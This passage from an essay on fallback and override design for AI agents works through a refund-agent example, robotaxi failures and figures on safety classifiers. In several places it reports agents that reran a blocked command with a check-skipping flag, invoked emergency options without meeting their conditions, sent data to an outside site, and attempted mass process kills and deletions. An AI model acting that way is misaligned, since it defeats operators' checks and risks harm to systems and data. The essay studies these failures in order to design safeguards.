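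Later incidents had different causes. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July in 2026. A stopped car isn't necessarily in a stable state, because waiting drains its battery. A map of power cuts would not have helped in November, when Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

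### The Cruise collision

If stopping in place can cause harm, a car could pull over instead. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had designed its cars to do this after many kinds of collision. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and steered right but still hit the pedestrian, then came to a stop.

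According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between pulling over and staying still after a collision, based on factors such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over. The car dragged the pedestrian, who was pinned underneath, about 20 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023).

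Pulling over is often the right choice, and the car apparently did so as its designers intended. The error was in its estimate of the situation, as it was when aircraft protections acted on false sensor data. A system may need its fallback because its information has become unreliable. The refund agent's harness could make a similar mistake by treating a missing confirmation as a failed payment and sending the money again.

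When the state is uncertain, the shop can compare what each fallback would do if the estimate were wrong. Suppose the harness estimates that a £40 payment to a customer failed. If that is wrong, paying again loses the shop £40, while holding the payment for an hour loses the customer nothing, because they have already been paid. Holding is the better default here, although waiting can do more harm in other cases, such as when an ambulance stays parked.

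Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in 10 million miles would take about 30 million miles without such a crash. Ordinary driving would rarely expose the fault, so developers have to test fallbacks in simulation with deliberately wrong state estimates.

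### When every agent asks for help

The blackout problem can arise in any deployment that hands difficult cases to people. Suppose a retailer runs 500 refund agents, each of which asks human reviewers one question an hour. The reviewers can answer 1,000 an hour between them, so they are busy only half the time. Then confirmations from the payment service stop arriving, and each agent starts asking six questions an hour.

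| | Normal | During the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per hour | 500 | 3,000 |
| Answers per hour | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Growth of the backlog per hour | None | 2,000 |
| Backlog after 30 minutes | None | 1,000 |
| Wait for a new question after 30 minutes | Very short | About 1 hour |

In general, if questions arrive at rate λ and reviewers answer them at rate μ, a question that arrives at time t waits about

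W = (λ − μ)t / μ

which is twice the time since the fault began. When the fault ends after 30 minutes, the reviewers have spare capacity for only 500 old questions an hour, so clearing the backlog takes another two hours.

This calculation assumes that agents move on to other customers while they wait. If each agent stops until it gets an answer, as Waymo's cars did, the queue stops growing once the agents still working produce only as many questions as the reviewers can answer. At that point, about 333 of the 500 agents would be waiting at any time, for 20 minutes each, and the other 167 would be working. Waiting times may look better on a chart, even though two-thirds of the agents would be stopped.

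Tripling the number of reviewers would solve the problem, but most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Reducing the number of questions is much cheaper. A single decision can settle most of the questions, as with a flood of outage alerts. One staff member could suspend payments for all the agents at once, much as Waymo can now mark a blacked-out region. The harness could also stop accepting new cases when the backlog reaches 250 questions, a 15-minute wait, which in this example would happen seven and a half minutes into the fault.

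Among the remaining questions, reviewers should see payments with an unknown outcome before refunds that nobody has started, because an unresolved payment can turn into a double payment while it waits. Waymo told the city that it had introduced a form of triage for operational problems, but it declined to disclose how many remote workers it has for each car, so outsiders can't do this calculation for its fleet.

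Each question also needs a time limit and a safe default if nobody answers. A request to pay can expire without a payment, but a question about a payment already made can't simply expire, so code should keep a record of it and block further refunds on that order.

### Deciding when to return

Suppose the harness suspends payments whenever the payment service takes more than two seconds to reply, and restores them when it takes less. If reply times vary between 1.9 and 2.1 seconds, the harness will keep suspending and restoring payments, and each switch may interrupt another refund. The usual solution, called hysteresis, is to use separate thresholds. For example, the harness could suspend payments at two seconds and restore them only after replies have stayed below one second for 15 minutes.

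Hobbs and colleagues call a fallback latched if it stays in control until a stated release condition holds, and unlatched if it gives up control as soon as the system is back in a safe state. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be both safe and stable before the advanced controller takes over again. One way to check stability is to wait until the service has worked without interruption for a set time. Suppose payments resume after 15 minutes of uninterrupted service, and a faulty service works for five minutes at a time on average, with each working spell equally likely to end at any moment. Only about 5% of these spells (e⁻³) would last long enough to bring payments back too early.

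A long wait isn't always appropriate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets rules for cars that park themselves. If a car only seems to leave its operational design domain, for instance because of a brief positioning error, it may continue as soon as the system confirms that it is still inside. If the system recognises damage or misuse, the car must go straight to a minimal risk condition, and may leave that condition if a person switches it to manual mode and drives. The shop could similarly let the harness resume by itself after one slow reply, but require a person to restore payments after a double refund.

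### Reconciling unfinished actions

The shop's records may still disagree after the payment service is healthy again. The harness should first empty the retry queue, then go through every payment the log lists as about to be made and compare the other two records.

| Payment service | Order database | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Paid once | No refund | Code records the refund |
| Paid once | Refund recorded | Close the case if the customer has had an email |
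| Not paid | No refund | Start the case again with fresh data |
| Not paid | Refund recorded | Staff decide whether to pay or correct the record |
| Still processing | Either | Wait, and block further refunds on the order |
| Paid twice | Either | Staff contact the customer |

The "still processing" row is easy to overlook. A payment that hasn't gone through at 15:00 may go through at 15:05, so treating it as unpaid would recreate the original problem. Customers who heard nothing during the outage may also have written again, so the harness should attach those messages to their existing cases instead of opening new ones.

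A three-hour outage at a shop that handles 10,000 refunds a month affects about 42 cases, which staff could check in an afternoon. The retailer with 500 agents would need code to resolve the simple rows so that staff review only the contradictions.

### Restoring service in stages

Once the records agree, the shop could restore the agent's authority in steps:

1. The agent looks up orders and answers questions.
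2. It prepares refunds, and staff approve each one.
3. It pays refunds of up to £40 by itself, with a low hourly cap.
4. Its normal limits apply again.

At each step, the shop needs enough successful cases to justify moving to the next step. Even after forty correct refunds in a row, the failure rate could still be about 7%. Restoring all the agents at once could also flood the reviewers with questions left over from the outage.

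Robotaxi companies already restore service in stages. Waymo resumed rides the day after the blackout except in areas that were still without power. Cruise put its corrected software in supervised test cars first and committed to installing it in the driverless fleet before that fleet returned to the road. Both approaches limit the harm if the problem persists, but Cruise's also tests the fix.

A repair may not work. On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways, and restrictions and corrective measures followed. In November, three Waymo cars entered another construction closure, on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from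 the state's freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets. The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

The shop should set a similar condition for restoring the agent's authority to pay. If missing confirmations caused the agent to pay customers twice, the shop should first switch the confirmations off in a test and check that the agent pays each customer only once. A week of normal refunds would not test the repair. The shop should also repeat the agent's ordinary tests, since the repaired agent is a new version.

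## Which limits on agents should be hard and which soft

While the shop has suspended the refund agent's authority to pay, it still owes some customers money, and a few of them will have a good reason to want it today. Staff can decide whether to lift the suspension for them. In a Boeing 777, the pilot who meets a limit also decides whether to exceed it, but the shop's limits constrain software, so it can leave that decision to staff instead of the agent. For example, the £100 cap is a hard limit for the agent but a soft one that staff can exceed.

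Calling an agent's limit "hard" or "soft" therefore means little unless we also say for whom. In Microsoft's cloud agent, this depends on a person's role. Operators can manage the agent's shared settings, but only administrators can approve or delegate its most powerful actions. The agent never gains more authority than the person it is working for. In the shop, a customer who writes "your manager has already approved this" has no authority to lift the cap, so the agent can't lift it on that customer's behalf.

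### What an override is worth

A simple model can show when an override is worth having. Suppose a limit blocks an action, and let

- q be the chance that the action was needed
- B be the loss from blocking a needed action
- H be the harm from a wrong action
- s be the chance that the overrider releases a needed action
- r be the chance that the overrider releases a wrong one

A hard limit costs qB on average. A soft limit costs q(1 − s)B for needed actions that stay blocked, plus (1 − q)rH for wrong actions that get through. The soft limit is better when

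q·s·B > (1 − q)·r·H

With s = 0.8, r = 0.1, B = 10 and H = 100, if only 5% of blocked actions were needed, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 9.5, so the limit should be hard. If 60% were needed, the left side is 4.8 and the right side is 4.0, so a soft limit is slightly better. The two sides are equal when q, the share of blocked actions that were needed, is rH/(rH + sB), or about 56%.

The model leaves out the time people spend on overrides, which counts against soft limits. It also treats q as known. Staff could estimate q by reviewing past blocks, but a small sample won't settle a close case. If a review finds that 12 of 20 blocked refunds were needed, the true share could plausibly be from 36% to 81%.

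### The agent, a second model or a person

An agent that can override its own limit has usually decided that it wants the action, so both s and r are close to 1. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose deployment command failed a safety check, and which then reran the command with an option that skips the check. In Unfinished-Bench, agents likewise used emergency options after reading the conditions for using them, which they did not meet. A warning may still help an agent notice an honest mistake, but the shop shouldn't rely on it for payments.

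A second model does much better, at least on familiar kinds of action. In Claude Code's auto mode, a fast first-stage classifier leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one blocked. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the second stage, those figures were 0.4% and 17%. If we treat the first stage as the limit and the second as the overrider, the share of wrongly blocked actions it released, s, is (8.5 − 0.4)/8.5, or about 0.95. The share of correctly blocked actions it released, r, is (17 − 6.6)/(100 − 6.6), or about 0.11. The estimate of r is uncertain because the test included only 52 dangerous actions, of which the second stage released about five.

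In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. That suggests it would do worse when the user's instructions are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested the classifier on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The classifier missed 70% of the risky actions it reviewed, according to *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, BestHub's summary of the study.

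A person can be the best or nearly the worst judge of when to override a limit, depending on what they are asked to approve. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved about 86% of the dangerous commands, including 110 of the 116 that auto mode let through, so adding their review to the classifier's would have helped very little. But Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents to them, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but they show that people read the plans.

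The table applies the model to each overrider, with B = 10 and H = 100. For the inattentive person, r comes from the testers and s from the 97% of prompts that real users approve.

| Who can override | s | r | Soft limit is better if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 1 | 1 | 91% |
| An inattentive person | 0.97 | 0.86 | 90% |
| A careful person (the example above) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 56% |
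| A second model | 0.95 | 0.11 | 54% |

A reviewer who approves almost everything is barely better than letting the agent decide.

A deployment can let both a second model and the user override limits on the agent. In Anthropic's auto mode, the second stage of the classifier releases most harmless commands without asking the user. Anthropic has designed the classifier never to approve a few actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside site. The user can still take those actions by leaving auto mode or running the command personally, so the limits are hard for the agent and the second model but soft for the user.

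### How unusual states change the numbers

Suppose the shop has added the £2,000 hourly cap on total refunds. It normally pays about 14 refunds an hour, or £560 if each is £40. On an ordinary day, a request that exceeds the cap probably comes from a fault or fraud, so q might be 5%. After a three-hour outage, 42 customers are waiting for refunds totalling £1,680. If the agent tries to pay them and the usual 14 within an hour, the total comes to £2,240. Many of the requests that the cap then blocks are genuine, so q might rise to 60%.

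By the earlier calculation, staff should now be able to override the cap. But the outage has also left the shop's records out of date, so some of the waiting customers may already have their money, and staff have many more cases than usual. If s falls to 0.5 and r rises to 0.4, the two sides of the formula become 3.0 and 16, and the hard limit is better again. The shop should therefore reconcile its records before it lets staff raise the cap. Reconciling them would bring s and r back towards normal while there are still genuine refunds to pay.

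A second model has the same problem if it can't see what has changed. Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic designed it this way so that neither the agent nor a malicious web page could get an action approved by arguing for it. A similar classifier in the shop would see a £65 refund request but no sign that half the order was missing. Anthropic has since started showing its classifier the state of a project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work. Similarly, the shop's harness, rather than the agent, could report to the second model which tools are working.

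People's judgement may also get worse as agents improve. Kalache (2026) argues in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* that engineers learn how their systems fail by handling routine incidents. If agents take over that work, engineers will have had less practice when a hard case reaches them. Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, raises the same concern in the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*. Neither gives data, but the shop could guard against the problem with little effort by having staff handle a few ordinary refunds every week.

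### Payments and queries

The next table applies the rule to three of the refund agent's actions, with invented costs. The agent has s = r = 1, and staff have s = 0.8 and r = 0.1. The last two columns each give the value of an override, followed by its expected harm.

| Blocked action | q | B | H | If the agent can override | If staff can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of £250 on a £300 order | 95% | £5 | £250 | £4.75 against £12.50 | £3.80 against £1.25 |
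| Refund of £250 more than the customer paid | 1% | £5 | £250 | £0.05 against £247.50 | £0.04 against £24.75 |
| Order lookup during an unfamiliar fault | 90% | £1 | £0.01 | £0.90 against £0.001 | Not needed |

The limit on the £250 refund should be hard for the agent and soft for staff, as the shop's cap already is. Letting the agent exceed it would gain little because the shop can still pay tomorrow, and could do a lot of harm because the shop may never recover a wrong payment. Refunding more than the customer paid is almost never legitimate, so that limit should be hard for staff too. A manager who finds a real exception can change the rule itself, separately from handling the case.

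Even the agent's own judgement is good enough for the lookup, so the shop might as well allow it and keep a log. Allowing lookups frees an investigating agent to do most of its work. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9% of the tool calls made by an agent at Amazon Web Services only read data.

Some actions that look like reading can still do harm. Microsoft's agent once had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for viewing images, so it found a free text-recognition website and sent the picture there. If the picture had contained a customer's data, that would have been a leak. The shop should treat any request that sends data to a new destination as an action with a side effect.

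### Agents that repair outages

Keeping the refund agent out of degraded states causes the shop some delay. The same rule would make an outage-repair agent useless, because that agent works only when something is broken.

*On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) argues that AI agents should be the first to respond to every alert, fix what they can and call an engineer only for a genuinely new problem. Engineers' attention is scarce, so teams set alarms to sound only for fairly large problems. An agent could also investigate small signs of trouble, such as slow requests getting 3% slower. Tane is building a company on this idea.

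Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replies that an agent may not call for help when it should. It may attempt a repair, make the outage worse and keep trying. Engineers who join later then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents have changed, perhaps while the agents are still changing things. This is a prediction, and Hochstein expects agents to handle many ordinary incidents successfully first. But agents have already attempted drastic actions. Anthropic reports that one of its own agents tried to stop processes in about 2,000 groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

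The main question is whether an agent can tell that a problem is new to it. Palcuie describes a recurring fault in which a store of saved calculations fails and the servers have to repeat a lot of work. Requests and errors then rise together. Each time, Claude concluded that Anthropic needed more servers, and Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. An agent that makes this mistake won't call an engineer, because the problem looks familiar.

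The models in that account date from around the start of 2026, and newer ones are much better at diagnosis. *SREGym* (Clark, Su et al., 2026) tested agents on 90 faults in live systems. The best agent both identified the cause and repaired the fault in 60.7% of runs. Agents generally did worse on 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks did not cover. OpenAI's Codex had a success rate of 15.4% on these, compared with 57.8% on problems taken from those benchmarks. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing Devin Oncall* that by October their company's agent, using either GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, solved all 17 faults in a smaller version of the benchmark. But they write that agents in real systems still stop at the first plausible cause, so they use a second agent to challenge the first one's conclusions.

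Overlapping faults are harder. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at a time. For each fault, an agent earned a third of the credit for connecting it with its alerts, a third for then locating the cause and a third for repairing it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and agents almost never finished a repair while the fault was still active. The test was designed to be harsher than a typical hour in a real system, and the agent had less than two minutes each time it was called, but a serious outage can be more like this test than like a single fault.

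Neither side's argument requires one rule for every repair. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, compare two repairs that might each have a 70% chance of success. Clearing a cache affects little else and is easy to undo, while restarting a database affects many services and is hard to undo. Suppose that waiting for an engineer costs £1,500, a mistaken cache clearance costs £50 and a mistaken database restart costs £10,000. If the agent acts alone, either repair has an expected benefit of 0.7 × £1,500 = £1,050, but the expected harm is 0.3 × £50 = £15 for the cache and 0.3 × £10,000 = £3,000 for the database. The agent should therefore clear the cache at once and wait for an engineer before restarting the database.

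*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) turns this idea into a score:

C = 1 − (b/b_max)(1 − v)

Here b is the estimated spread of the action's effects, b_max is the widest spread among the repairs under consideration, and v is how easily engineers can reverse that type of action (0.90 for undoing a configuration change, 0.10 for a restart). The agent acts alone if C is at least 0.6, and otherwise a person reviews the action. A restart therefore goes ahead without review only if its spread is at most 44% of the widest. The weakness is that spread is measured only relative to the other repairs, so a restart that affects 40 services when the widest repair affects 100 scores the same as one that affects 4 when the widest affects 10. An absolute limit on b would fix this.

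Dai and colleagues set separate limits on an action's spread, reversibility and uncertainty, and the agent can't take the action alone if it exceeds any of them. They measure uncertainty by how much five predictive models disagree about the outcome, which should reveal some unfamiliar states. In their tests, the rate of failed or harmful repairs fell from 18.3% with a fixed list of repairs to 11.2%, and the system referred 36.5% of decisions to people. The system refers fewer cases when staff are busy. This saves their time on an ordinary night, but in a widespread outage it would give the agent more freedom just when its diagnoses are least reliable.

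Hochstein's scenario is also a reason to limit repeated attempts, but a very low limit would stop some repairs that would have succeeded. One agent in Clark and colleagues' tests averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, and it still repaired the fault in about 60% of those runs. A better rule is to make the agent undo a failed repair before it tries another, so that engineers who take over mostly face the original fault. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a network agent that saves a device's settings before changing them. The system restores the settings automatically if the device's condition gets worse. When engineers take over, the agent should also lose the ability to make changes until an engineer restores it, so that the two don't work against each other.

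Several companies already let agents investigate freely but restrict the repairs they make. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Most often, it proposes a fix that an engineer reviews and deploys. Tane also wants engineers to approve or reject many of the fixes agents propose, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about which repairs agents can make without approval.

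### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

Engineers know an aircraft's limits far better than anyone knows an agent's, which is a good reason not to base hard limits on predictions of an agent's behaviour. In the quiet month described earlier, about 98% of the refunds the detector flagged were ordinary, so q was very high and a block should have been easy to lift. But the shop can measure exactly how much money leaves its account, so it can set hard limits on such effects even if it doesn't know why the agent requested a payment.

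Agents also differ from pilots in that operators can pause and copy them. A pause makes B smaller, which favours hard limits. A refund can wait until morning, while a pilot about to hit a mountain has seconds. Copying lets engineers try a repair on a replica of the system first. Dai and colleagues collected their data this way, resetting the replica after each attempt. But the comparison with aircraft is still fair for unfinished actions, because pausing an agent doesn't stop the outage it was repairing or a payment it has already sent, and a replica of the shop's software doesn't include the payment company's records.

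The most serious difference is that hundreds of agents can make the same mistake at once. Suppose 500 agents each request one wrong £40 refund, and a second model releases wrong refunds 10% of the time. If its errors are independent, it releases about 50, costing £2,000. If its errors all have the same cause, there might be a 90% chance that it releases none and a 10% chance that it releases all 500, costing £20,000. The average loss is the same, so the formula for hard and soft limits gives the same result for both cases, even though a £20,000 loss could ruin a small shop.

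Aircraft can share a fault as well. The software flaw behind the Qantas accident was present on other aircraft too, and MCAS brought down two planes. But pilots don't run on the aircraft's software, so their mistakes are less likely to coincide with the software's. A second model offers less of this protection. When Clark and colleagues simulated an intermittent disk error, two different agents blamed the application in every run, and neither suggested checking the disk. Somarouthu's team puts its most ambiguous questions to models from three providers and gathers more evidence when the models disagree. That should help, although all three could still agree on the wrong answer.

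A cap on the total works even if the models all make the same mistake. If all 500 agents share the £2,000 hourly cap, they can't pay out more than that in an hour, however many of them are wrong. The cap should be hard for every agent and reviewing model, and only a member of staff should be able to raise it.
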